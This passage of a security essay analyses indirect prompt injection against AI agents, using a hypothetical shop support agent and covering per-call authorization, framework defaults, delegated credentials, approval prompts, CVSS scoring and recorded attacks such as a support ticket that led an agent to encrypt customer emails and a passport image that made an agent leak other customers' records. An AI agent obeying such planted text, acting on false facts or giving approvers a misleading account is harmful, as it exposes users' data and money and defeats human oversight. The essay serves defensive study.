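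Lan, Kaul and colleagues propose another difference in *Silent Egress* (2026). In their scenario, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and text in the page leads it to send private data from the conversation to the attacker's server. They argue that in the traditional case it is unclear which principal the deputy serves, while here it is unclear what the principal intended. This is partly right, because the agent has one user throughout, she did want it to use the web, and her short request doesn't list the addresses she would approve of. But the distinction is too sharp, because Ye and colleagues found that models can also mistake who is speaking and register text from a web page as the user's own words.

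Tymshare's programmers knew that the compiler's debugging output was for the user and the statistics were for the company, and they had written separate code for each. But they had no way to express that distinction to the operating system.

The shop's agent has the same old problem with the payment system. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the agent's version as a case where the agent is authorised but the use is not intended, which also describes the compiler. The new problem is that an agent has no separate code for each purpose. The model works out what an action is for while it reads, and some of what it reads may come from the attacker.

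With Hardy's hat-switching call, the compiler would have specified the right authority every time, whatever file name the user typed. If a language model had to state whose authority each refund request relied on, it would do so after reading the ticket, so the ticket could influence that answer too. This is why David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". *AgentCap* similarly requires the model to declare a purpose for each tool call, which the system checks against a list of permitted purposes. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't treat the declaration as evidence that the call is benign, because the model supplies it.

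## The missing check between the model's decision and the action

Suppose the stranger's ticket gets the model to issue a call to refund $200 on another customer's order. No money moves until the shop's application runs the call and the payment system accepts it. A more cautious shop also requires an employee's approval. If none of these steps includes an independent check, the refund goes through.

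### Tool exposure and per-call authorization

Tool exposure is the choice of which tools an agent can call. The shop has given its agent tools for lookups, refunds and replies, but none for deleting customer accounts, so no ticket can make it delete an account. Limiting the tools doesn't prevent the stranger's refund, because the agent needs the refund tool for its ordinary work. Preventing that refund requires per-call authorization, a check outside the model of whether this call with these values is allowed now.

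Many applications check the form of a call. If the refund tool expects an order number and an amount, the application can reject a call in which the amount is a word. But another customer's order number has the same form as the right one, so the stranger's refund passes this check.

Quarkslab, a security company, built a small medical assistant as a demonstration. Its tool fetched the record of whichever patient number the model supplied, so a patient logged in as number 1 could get another patient's record by asking for it. Quarkslab then added a sentence to the system prompt that restricted the assistant to the logged-in patient, and the same request failed. A document with hidden text still led the assistant to retrieve and print the record of patient 2. The model was old and small, so the ease of the attack is weak evidence about current models.

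Quarkslab's repair doesn't depend on the model. The tool compares the requested patient number with the one in the login session, which no document can change. An even shorter version takes the number from the session and doesn't let the model supply it. Meta's support assistant seems to have lacked a similar check when, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported, it linked new email addresses to Instagram accounts for people who didn't own the accounts.

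### What three frameworks check by default

Many developers build agents on a framework, a library of ready-made code that runs the loop between the model and its tools. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public source code of two such frameworks in June 2026, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, along with the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He uses "capability gate" to mean a limit on which tools are exposed to the model. For one fixed version of each codebase, he examined whether the code checks the concrete values in a call against a rule after the model emits it, and refuses the call if no rule allows it.

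LangChain's code takes the tool's name from the model's output, finds that tool and runs it with the model's values, usually after checking their form. A developer can attach functions that observe each call, but these can't reliably block it. The developer can also add a step that asks a person to approve the call, though LangChain doesn't include one by default. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns a "not found" result to the model and doesn't treat the attempt as a security event.

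The Stripe toolkit has a list of allowed actions, and a merchant can restrict its Stripe key to certain kinds of request. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on the amount, the customer and the payment exactly as the model supplied them.

All three frameworks limit which tools an agent has, but none authorizes individual calls by default. *Delegation Without Trust*, a study of agents that hand work to other agents, reports the same result for LangGraph from a test in which a scripted agent made calls outside its task and they went through. This makes it unlikely that LangGraph's code was misread.

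The audit covers public code and its defaults, which a company may have changed in its own agent. Mellafe Zuvic worked alone, tested no live service and couldn't inspect the server that Stripe itself runs for agents. He describes the findings as designs that leave the check to the developer, not as vulnerabilities in the usual sense.

### The payout account

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic ran LangChain's real code with a simulated merchant payment system. The agent had a tool for changing the payout account, which receives the merchant's earnings. He fixed the model's output in advance as a call to this tool that named an attacker's account, without trying to fool a model. LangChain ran the call, and the simulated system recorded the new account. With a real merchant, later earnings would have gone to the attacker.

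He then sent the same call through ScopeGate, his own checking program. ScopeGate's list of verified payout accounts contained only the merchant's, so the program refused the call and the tool never ran.

The demonstration shows how the framework handles such a call once a model has made it. A companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result. Because he fixed the model's output in advance, the demonstration can't show how often a model would make such a call. The paper's separate comparison of 27 models found large differences in how often they did.

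ScopeGate uses no language model. It compares each call with a policy that the operator has written, and makes five checks:

1. Scope: the policy must mention the tool.
2. Authorization: any value that the policy restricts, such as an account or a web address, must be on the list of permitted values.
3. Money ceiling: a payment must be an ordinary number between zero and the maximum.
4. Idempotency: where the policy demands it, the call must come with a key from a trusted source that identifies the request, which limits the harm from repeating it.
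5. Default deny: ScopeGate refuses every call that doesn't pass all the other checks, including any call that causes an error during checking.

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 prepared ways of getting an unauthorized call past these checks. None worked on the current version, but one had worked on an earlier version, which tested whether a payment was greater than the ceiling. Computers have a special value, NaN, for results that aren't numbers, and any test of whether it is greater than something comes out false, so a payment of NaN passed.

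In another test, a language model played the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. Of the other rounds, nine produced malformed output and two produced harmless calls, which ScopeGate allowed. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but a program that wrongly refused one legitimate call in ten would still pass a test that small about a third of the time.

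The payout account is also easy to check because a merchant usually has one correct account and can record it in advance, whereas the correct order for a refund changes with every ticket. Checking the order against the login session, or using a capability limited to the customer's own orders, would stop the stranger's refund but not a refund to a real customer who falsely claims a lamp is broken. Per-call authorization therefore reduces the number of unchecked actions, often by a lot, but some will remain in any shop that takes customers' word for anything.

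### Why the policy must come from outside the model

Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, directly or indirectly. If the model could add accounts to the verified list, the text that made it name an attacker's account could also make it add that account to the list. The check would then compare one model output with another. He extends the rule to policies that a model drafts before the agent starts work and to updates during a conversation.

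Many researchers would find this too strict. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems for setting an agent's permissions to suit each user. In five of them, a model predicts the permissions from context, typically the user's request, and the user specifies nothing. This is appealing because few people want to write rules for their email assistant.

Whether it is dangerous to let the model write the rules depends on what it has read. If it writes them from the user's request before opening any document, a document can't have influenced them. But the user may be the attacker, as in a public chat window, or someone may have tampered with the model itself, a case Mellafe Zuvic also wants ScopeGate to contain. His rule is stricter than indirect prompt injection alone requires, but an auditor can verify that a person wrote a list much more easily than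 that a model had read nothing harmful before writing one.

### What a credential tells the service

If the application runs the refund call unchecked, the payment system is the next place to stop it. The payment system receives a valid key, which shows that the request came from the shop's agent. But as with Tymshare's compiler, the request doesn't show whose instructions led to it.

The service receives even less information when one agent hands work to another. *Delegation Without Trust*, published in August 2026, models a common arrangement in which the main agent passes its own credential to its helpers unchanged. Suppose the shop's agent delegated a refund to a helper this way. The helper would only need to refund one order, but the same credential would also let it look up all 10,000 customers, and the services couldn't distinguish it from the main agent.

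The study measured the effect in 2,000 random hand-offs in a simulated system with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised helper with a passed-on credential could take all 8,100. The study then added a broker, a program that gives each helper a new, short-lived token limited to its task and checks the token at every call. With the broker, a compromised helper could take 1.5 actions on average. The 8,100 figure depends on the size of the system the researchers chose to simulate, and they put more weight on the finding that the number of actions a helper can take no longer grows with the system. That is fair, though the finding follows almost directly from how the broker works. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles.

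By default, the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the study's eight requirements, which include narrowing authority at each hand-off and making decisions outside the model. This finding comes from running LangGraph and inspecting the code of the other two. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, partly met some of the requirements. MCP's tokens expire quickly and work with only one server, but MCP doesn't force a helper's token to be narrower than the main agent's or record which agents a request passed through.

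A standard also can't help unless it is used. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a survey by Zhou and colleagues, which found that more than 40% of 7,973 live MCP servers offered tools without requiring any credential.

The broker would check who made the request and for which task, but not whether the customer's complaint was true. A refund on that complaint may be the one action the attacker wanted out of the helper's 1.5 actions.

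A service can, however, get approval directly from a person. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the documentation for the server that the audit left out, describes such a step. When an agent using someone's Stripe login tries to create a refund or send money, Stripe can hold the request until that person opens a link and approves it in Stripe's dashboard. The request expires after 24 hours without approval. This check is separate from any approval setting in the agent's software, so it still gives some protection if a developer forgets to turn that setting on.

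This closes part of the gap that Mellafe Zuvic found in the toolkit. The documentation marks refunds and transfers as needing confirmation, but not creating a coupon or cancelling a subscription. Account owners can add their own rules. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* lists subscription cancellations among the actions that can require approval, along with payouts requested with a key that Stripe has tagged as an agent's. Stripe also announced that from December 2026 its MCP server would reject keys without that tag. The tag shows that a request probably comes from software with a model in it, which is a good reason for more caution, but Stripe can't use it to determine who influenced the model.

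### What the person approving can see

Human approval works only if the person can see what is wrong with a request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. Others ask whether to allow an action without giving any context.

Even a prompt with an explanation can mislead. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked agents with false facts instead of commands. Agents rely on details such as who wrote a comment or which button on a page is which, because their own software normally supplies them. The planted text imitated these details, so the agent kept doing what its user had asked, but with information from the attacker.

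In one demonstration, a developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended. The agent mistakes a stranger's comment for the maintainer's and proposes to run the stranger's command. This worked against Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. All three ask for approval before they run a command, but the reasoning they displayed attributed the fix to the maintainer. In another demonstration, a planted product review made browser agents click a "buy" button when they were trying to load more reviews. One of them, Claude in Chrome, asked for approval to click an element, but didn't identify the element or give a reason.

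In such a case, the developer's approval is not an independent check, because he judges the command by the model's account and the attacker supplied the crucial fact in that account. He could check the project's page himself. But in a third demonstration, where the agent reviews and merges a stranger's code, checking for himself would mean repeating the review he had asked the agent to do.

Choi and colleagues also tested these attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in a simulated office and bank. Without added defences, 49.1% of 108 false-fact attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 attacks that used commands. The model's resistance to commands evidently didn't extend to false facts. One defence used a second model to review the agent's actions and refer suspicious ones to a person. It let 94 of the 108 false-fact attacks through and referred 14, but it gave the right reason for only one, so the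 other 13 warnings would have misled the person about what was wrong.

The researchers ran these attacks themselves, and The Hacker News found no public report of anyone using the method against real victims. Woohyuk Choi told the site in July that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had confirmed the problem, and that he had not heard of a fix.

Better approval prompts help up to a point. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each to approve or deny. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file's name looks ordinary, so a rule that checked only the tool and the recipient would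 also allow the request, even though the agent went wrong several steps earlier when it copied the invoices.

Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt, and half of the requests were unsafe:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
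| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing volunteers more facts. Stating the consequence improved results further, but that gain may be due to chance, since only 20 volunteers read each prompt. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long over each decision as those who read the shortest prompt.

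Those volunteers also knew that their job was to judge requests. People at work mostly see harmless requests and get used to approving them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably fine, so the figure is not alarming by itself. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

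The testers had no code of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful than a developer at work. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files in real use and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

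Anthropic responded by having a classifier, another model, review Claude Code's actions by default. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test, far more than the testers did. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent approval prompts and a model reviewer they could neither inspect nor fully control. In the Claude chatbot, an action set to "Needs approval" sometimes went ahead without a prompt.

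### Leaving the checks to the integrator

Framework developers can reply that these checks are the job of the integrator, the company that connects an agent to its own systems. LangChain takes this position in its *security policy*, where it tells developers to grant only the permissions an application needs and to assume that a model may use any credential in every way the credential allows. This division of labour is reasonable because, unlike the shop, LangChain has no way of knowing which payout account belongs to a merchant or which orders belong to a customer.

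Quarkslab's check takes a few lines of code, and the broker in *Delegation Without Trust* needs about 2.6 microseconds per decision, which is negligible beside the time a model takes to respond. Writing the rules and keeping them correct takes more work. Someone has to decide which values are acceptable for each tool, revise the rules when the business changes, and make sure no call reaches a service without passing through the check.

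Rules for an agent's actions must be strict enough to stop attacks but loose enough to allow ordinary work. In Choi and colleagues' tests, Progent, a system that applies a policy to each tool call, cut the success rate of false-fact attacks from 49.1% to 22.2%, while the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell only from 86.5% to 81.4%. Progent stopped the attacks whose false values its policies happened to restrict. Strictly tracking the origin of every value stopped all the attacks, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks. Choi and colleagues know of no practical way to generate detailed policies automatically with high accuracy.

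Hossain and colleagues found a better balance with a monitor that traces what each file came from and blocks calls that break the user's instructions. With one small model and a full record of the agent's actions, the monitor reduced the number of attacks that did harm from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. When part of the record was missing and the monitor blocked whatever it couldn't assess, the completion rate dropped to 76.7%. A company whose agent uses several outside services may well have such gaps in its records.

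Added checks can also lapse without anyone noticing. Arcjet's *LangChain agent guard*, the manual for a commercial add-on, explains that the developer attaches a policy to each important tool by name, and that tools without a policy run unguarded. If a developer later renames the refund tool, its policy no longer applies. The add-on can catch this mistake by rejecting a policy that matches no tool, but only if the developer has given it a list of the tools.

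The integrator has to write the rules, but the framework determines what happens when a rule is missing. LangChain could refuse to run any tool that a developer has marked as moving money until someone supplies a rule for it. Getting started would take developers longer, and some would write a rule that allows everything. But a forgotten rule would then make a refund fail, and a customer would soon complain.

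## How this differs from a conventional software exploit

Conventional attacks can also start with a single input. Kaspersky's *Operation Triangulation* describes a spyware campaign that the security company discovered on its employees' iPhones in 2023. The spyware arrived in a message that the phone's owner never saw.

### One message and four flaws

The phone processed the message's attachment without any action by its owner. According to Dark Reading's *'Operation Triangulation' Spyware Attackers Bypass iPhone Memory Protections*, the attachment exploited a flaw that let the attackers run code on the phone. Another flaw let them read and write the phone's entire physical memory. On most other platforms, attackers who have exploited the kernel have full control, according to Schneier on Security's *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days*. But the iPhone still had a hardware protection,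 which the attackers bypassed through a hardware feature that Apple had never documented. They then deleted their traces and opened a web page in the background, where an exploit for the Safari browser gained root privileges and launched the next stages. Kaspersky counts four flaws in the chain, all unknown to Apple when the attacks began.

The stranger's attack on the shop is much shorter. He files a ticket, and the model uses the lookup and reply tools to disclose another customer's address. The shop's systems accept both calls, so nothing has to malfunction beyond the model's choice to make them.

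Both attacks start with one input, and neither needs the victim to click on anything. They differ in how many defects the attacker must exploit after the input arrives. If Apple had already fixed the memory flaw, the attackers' code would have run on the phone but got no further until they found another flaw to use instead. The stranger faces no such obstacle unless the shop has added an independent check.

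The iPhone attackers got full control of the phone, including things that no app had permission to touch. The stranger gets less, because they can only make the agent take actions that it can take without being checked.

A chain of four flaws is also unusually long, and some attacks on agents need more than one flaw. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) describes how researchers combined a prompt injection with two classic web flaws to steal emails, security codes and files from a victim who clicked once. Conventional exploits and attacks on agents therefore typically differ in how many flaws they need, but that number can't define either one.

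### What counts as the defect

Apple's engineers could point to each of the four flaws and say the phone should not have behaved that way. The defect in the shop's system is harder to identify. The form is supposed to accept text from strangers, the agent is supposed to read it, and the payment system is supposed to pay refunds the agent requests. The model made a bad choice, but its developer never promised that it would always choose well.

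Vendors and researchers disagree about such cases. In April 2026, Ox Security reported that the official code for MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, would run any operating-system command that someone entered when setting up a certain type of server. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that Anthropic and LangChain both called this expected behaviour. Anthropic said it wasn't a valid vulnerability because a user has to approve the change. Ox replied that tens of thousands of developers couldn't each be expected to find and fix the problem. This dispute concerned a configuration setting and didn't depend on a model misreading anything, but it was also unclear whose code was wrong.

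The same uncertainty affects CVEs, the numbers that a public catalogue gives to known vulnerabilities. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 22 January, records CVE-2026-21520, a flaw in Microsoft's product for building agents that let an attacker view sensitive information without logging in. Microsoft filed it under command injection, a much older type of flaw, and didn't use the term "prompt injection". A news report from April, *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*, identifies it as an indirect prompt injection discovered by Capsule Security. CSO Online (2026) covered it together with a prompt injection in Salesforce's Agentforce, which reportedly was critical but got no CVE.

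The standard list of software weaknesses now has a separate category for prompt injection. By mid-October 2026, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 19 vulnerabilities in that category. This is an undercount because it omits flaws, such as Microsoft's, that vendors filed elsewhere.

It is most useful for the shop to treat the missing check on each refund as the defect, because its staff can add that check but can't repair the model.

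### Whether a patch removes it

The corrected kernel removed the Linux flaw of April 2026, so an attacker who wanted root on an updated machine had to find a different one. Patches for prompt injection don't always remove the underlying flaw. In a Cloud Security Alliance post, researchers describe a flaw in Copilot Studio that they reported to Microsoft in 2025. Microsoft issued a fix within two months, and the researchers' injected text stopped working. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but the researchers' tests suggested it was mainly a filter that recognised the text they had reported. David C warns against relying on such filters because an attacker can rephrase the same request endlessly.

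Some patches remove a defect completely because the defect is in conventional code around the model. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of ready-made tools for agents, required a person's consent before running certain code. A crafted prompt could bypass that step, and Amazon fixed this in August 2026, according to GCVE's copy of the record. The update restored the independent check, though it can't have made any model harder to manipulate.

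David C's article of December 2025 argues that the name "prompt injection" encourages developers to expect too much from patches. SQL injection has a reliable fix, the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the user's text separately to fill the gap, so the database engine never treats that text as a command. A language model has no equivalent boundary to enforce. Developers can mark outside text as data or train the model to give it less weight, but David C describes these as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that a language model may be a bad choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

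This prediction about current models is unproven, but the argument for it is good. If anything, the difference is larger than the argument implies. Even a model that never obeyed a planted command could act on a lie, as in Choi and colleagues' false-fact attacks. A parameterised query avoids this problem because it only has to keep the customer's text out of the command, whether or not the text is true.

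David C also points to the history of SQL injection. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks didn't peak until around 2010, after many websites had been built around databases with little done about the risk. Better defaults later made such attacks rare. He fears that companies are now building language models into their products just as carelessly, and that there will be no comparable fix to adopt later.

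### What a detector can see

Kaspersky detected the iPhone attack by monitoring its own office Wi-Fi, even though the attackers had removed their traces from the phones. In the shop, the agent's log would show a lookup and then a reply, both from the usual account and both permitted.

In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, an article from the security company Trend Micro, Park calls this use of an agent's own tools "return-to-tool". The name refers to return-oriented programming, a technique for attacking computers that block code introduced by an intruder. The intruder instead strings together short pieces of code that the program already contains. In Park's comparison, the agent's approved tools are the pieces, and the attacker's text strings them together. A scanner that looks for foreign code therefore finds none in either case. But return-oriented programming normally starts with a memory flaw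 that lets the intruder take control of the program, and it uses the pieces in ways their programmers never intended. The stranger needs no memory flaw, and he uses the refund tool for its intended purpose of issuing refunds.

Park adds that conventional monitoring has nothing unusual to flag when every step uses the agent's own credentials. Something similar happened with the Copilot Studio flaw, where a filter meant to stop data leaks didn't trigger because the agent was authorised to send email, according to *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports a related point from Noma Security, another vendor. Defenders can watch the values an agent sends to a tool and the response that comes back, but they can't list in advance what a skill, an add-on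 file of instructions for the agent, will make the model do, because that depends on the rest of the conversation.

Still, Park exaggerates in saying that most existing security systems have no way to see such attacks. Fifty refunds in an hour would look odd even if each one were permitted. David C recommends logging tool calls, and possibly the model's full input and output. He expects attackers to need practice, so a run of failed calls may reveal them early. The stranger's ticket also stays in the shop's ticket system, where an investigator can read it later. But a single $200 refund on a plausible complaint would probably escape notice.

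Another approach is to look for malicious material before an agent uses it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Of the agent skills it flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (instructions hidden in a tool's description), and 44% contained instructions to send data out. None of the flagged skills ran code on installation or import, so a scanner that checked only for code that runs at installation would have missed them all. Of the flagged MCP servers, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code on installation or import.

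Ox sells security products, and its percentages cover only the components it flagged, so they don't measure how common malicious skills are. A skill is mainly text for a model to read and often contains nothing to run at installation, which helps explain the 0%. Such a skill may still direct the agent to download a malicious program later. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, from Snyk, another security vendor, treats suspicious downloads and malicious code as critical, alongside prompt injection. Snyk's team manually confirmed 76 cases of highly malicious skills in one marketplace's data from February 2026.

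Attackers also still use ordinary malicious code. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes a backdoor in LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach language models. The backdoored package was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was available in March.

### How severity is scored

Security teams often rank vulnerabilities by their CVSS score, which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, maintains the system. One of its metrics, "Privileges Required", is easy to misread when the target is an agent. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) defines it as the level of privileges an attacker must have before the attack. For a stranger who attacks the agent by filing a ticket, the value is "None", because anyone can file one. The agent's own permission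 to read 10,000 customer records doesn't affect this metric.

That permission counts under the impact metrics instead. FIRST (2019) tells analysts to compare the attacker's privileges before and after the attack and to score the change. In the notation used earlier, Privileges Required describes S, and the impact metrics describe the harm from whatever is in C but not in S. CVSS therefore fits attacks on agents surprisingly well for a system designed for conventional flaws.

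The records for four flaws in agent software show how this works, using scores from version 3.1 of the system:

| Product | What the attacker could get the agent to do | Privileges Required | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Disclose sensitive information | None | 7.5 |
| GitLab | Run commands that appeared to come from other users | Low | 7.3 |
| Amazon Strands Agents Tools | Run any Python code on its host machine | None | 8.1 |
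| MoviePilot | Run any command on its host machine | None | 8.8 |

MoviePilot's CVSS rating for "Privileges Required" is "None", even though its agent was working in an administrator's session, because the attacker only had to plant text in something the agent would read. GitLab's is "Low" because the attacker needed an account.

The Copilot Studio vulnerability has a CVSS score of 7.5. FIRST gives the same score, with the same value for every base metric, to a textbook flaw in which a web server discloses its administrator's password to anyone who sends the right request, so the score doesn't reflect anything specific to language models.

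CVSS scores also don't reflect how many defects an attack needs. FIRST's guidance lets analysts score a chain of flaws as a single attack by combining the easiest entry with the worst outcome. An attack that chains four iPhone flaws could therefore get the same score as one that needs an agent to make only one bad choice, even though the iPhone attack is much harder to build.

The score also doesn't include anything like p, the chance that an input succeeds. FIRST tells analysts to disregard the number of attempts an attack takes when they judge its complexity. Version 4.0 has a separate metric for conditions that may force an attacker to try repeatedly, and Amazon marked those conditions as present for its flaw. But that metric has only two values, so it can't distinguish a prompt that works half the time from one that works once in a thousand attempts.

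The User Interaction metric counts only human users other than the attacker. An agent that opens a ticket by itself isn't a user in this sense, so automating ticket reading can raise the severity score. People can disagree about how much a human step matters. Varonis rated the one-click attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot critical, while Microsoft gave it 6.5, a medium score, partly because the victim had to click, according to Expert Insights.

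A company can adjust a published CVSS score for its own set-up, such as by lowering the impact if it runs the software with fewer privileges. *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* describes a March 2026 version of a scoring system from the security organisation OWASP, which adds factors to CVSS for how independently an agent acts and which tools it can use. These additions are sensible, although a long list of tools matters much less if something independent of the agent checks every call.

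### Ordinary attacks that also use existing rights

Many conventional attacks also work without increasing anyone's access rights, as happened with Hardy's compiler in the 1970s, so the comparison with Triangulation makes attacks on agents look more novel than they are.

In SQL injection, the attacker's command runs with the web application's own rights to the database. For this reason, FIRST usually treats the application and database as part of one security scope, assuming they share credentials. Cross-site request forgery relies on the visitor's existing login. A thief with a bank or shop employee's password can do whatever that employee can do, and the login looks valid. Park is therefore wrong to say that AI systems are the first to let data act as instructions or to let a privileged program use its tools on untrusted input. Of the features Park lists, only the last, an unreliable decision-maker,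 is new.

These older attacks are easier to contain, however. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection. A website can stop forged requests by requiring a secret value that other sites' pages can't read. If someone steals a password, the shop can change it once it finds out, but replacing the agent's secret key wouldn't stop the stranger, who never had the key.

The remaining difference is that an agent combines properties that conventional software usually keeps apart. A payroll program has broad permissions, but it performs the same few operations every month. A web browser runs almost any program that a stranger's page contains, but it stops that program from reading the user's files. A spam filter built on a language model has no firm line between data and instructions, but it can only sort mail. The shop's agent has access to every customer's record, can combine its tool calls in an order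 that no programmer wrote down, and chooses that order after reading a stranger's text. The stranger doesn't need to know how the refund tool works, because the model turns ordinary sentences into correct calls.

This is a difference of degree. If the shop removed the refund tool and limited lookups to the logged-in customer, its agent would be more like the spam filter.

### A deceived employee

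Like an AI agent, a support clerk can look up any customer and combine actions as she sees fit, and a well-written email may persuade her to do something her employer wouldn't want. Since 2023, attackers have used web pages that tell visitors to prove they are human by running a command, which installs malware on their computers. This is very similar to an indirect prompt injection, except that it manipulates a person instead of a language model.

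People can be fooled too, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command. But a clerk normally knows that a customer's letter comes from a customer, whereas Ye and colleagues found that a model can process outside text as if its user had written it. A fraudster who wants to give the clerk orders has to impersonate her manager, and she can check with him in person. She also works slowly enough for someone to notice the fraud before she has refunded 10,000 orders, and she may remember a trick that a colleague fell for last week. Text that works on one shop's agent may also work on other shops' agents if they use the same model, whereas another clerk may not fall for the same lie.

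Other differences favour the agent over a clerk. The shop can give it the same misleading ticket a thousand times before letting it handle real ones, which no clerk would tolerate. The agent doesn't get tired. The shop can also limit its access to one customer's record per ticket, a restriction that would make a clerk's work unpleasant.

A dishonest insider poses a different problem from a deceived one. A clerk who wants to steal knows which records are valuable and can wait for a quiet day. A stranger trying to deceive the shop's agent lacks that knowledge and must get what he wants through a ticket. If the agent can search the shop's internal files, though, the stranger may be able to use it to find out what is worth stealing.

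Shops have long used refund limits, second signatures and audits to guard against both deceived and dishonest staff. These controls work even when nobody knows which clerk will fail. If a shop gives an AI agent a clerk's permissions but doesn't require a second signature, the agent is riskier than the clerk, even if both are equally easy to fool. The shop could test which is easier to fool by sending both the same false complaints and counting the refunds each grants.

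## Recorded attacks and the permissions they used

Researchers have already run an attack very similar to the stranger's. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, the sequel to Park's article, describes three experiments in which an outsider's text made an agent use its tools against its operator. In two of them, the text arrived in a support ticket.

### A support ticket and a passport

One of TrendAI's agents read each new ticket and gave it a priority. A scheduled task started the agent at regular intervals, with no employee involved. The agent only had to change one field in each ticket to set its priority, but its database account could also overwrite the customer records.

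The researchers chose a passphrase and filed a ticket that led the agent to encrypt every customer's email address with it. The agent used the database's built-in encryption functions, then set the ticket's priority as usual. It had standing instructions not to explain its database operations, so the operator saw only a reassuring final message. At a real company, customers could not have logged in by email or reset their passwords until someone recovered the passphrase or restored the addresses.

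All four premises hold in this case. The person who filed the ticket couldn't change the customer records, but the agent could, and nothing outside the model checked the agent's actions. The attack required no privilege escalation because the database account had permission to change the records from the start.

TrendAI built this agent and chose its permissions, so the experiment can't show how many companies run agents that could do as much damage. The researchers also went through seven versions of the ticket before one worked reliably. They repeated the attack with six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released in 2025 or earlier. They concede that newer models might refuse this wording, but they call the weakness architectural. The architecture does determine how much could be lost, but the likelihood of a loss depends on the model, and results from these older models are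 weak evidence about current ones.

TrendAI also built a copy of a system that banks use to check customers' identities. A customer uploads an image of a passport, conventional software turns it into text, and an agent copies the name, date of birth and other details into a database. The customer then sees his record on a web page and confirms it. When the researchers hid text in a passport image, the agent looked up other customers' passports and wrote their details into the researchers' record, so the confirmation page displayed them.

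In this system, a customer can upload a document and view one record, while the agent can read and write the entire database. TrendAI calls this "privilege gap" (the gap between S and G in the earlier notation) the root cause. The gap was wider than the job required, because an agent that only adds new records doesn't need to read old ones.

The researchers then tried 200 different hidden texts on 13 models, for 2,600 runs. Park had announced this as an attack "reproduced across 13 frontier models", but the claim in the sequel is only that most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked some or all of the data in response to at least one text. A model that leaked part of one record in 200 attempts would count. This result is enough to support premise 4, but it doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed.

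### How the data gets out

An agent that has read confidential information can leak it only if it has a way to pass it on. In the passport system, the information leaked through a page that the attacker could view. In other systems, attackers have extracted information through features that few designers would think of as permissions.

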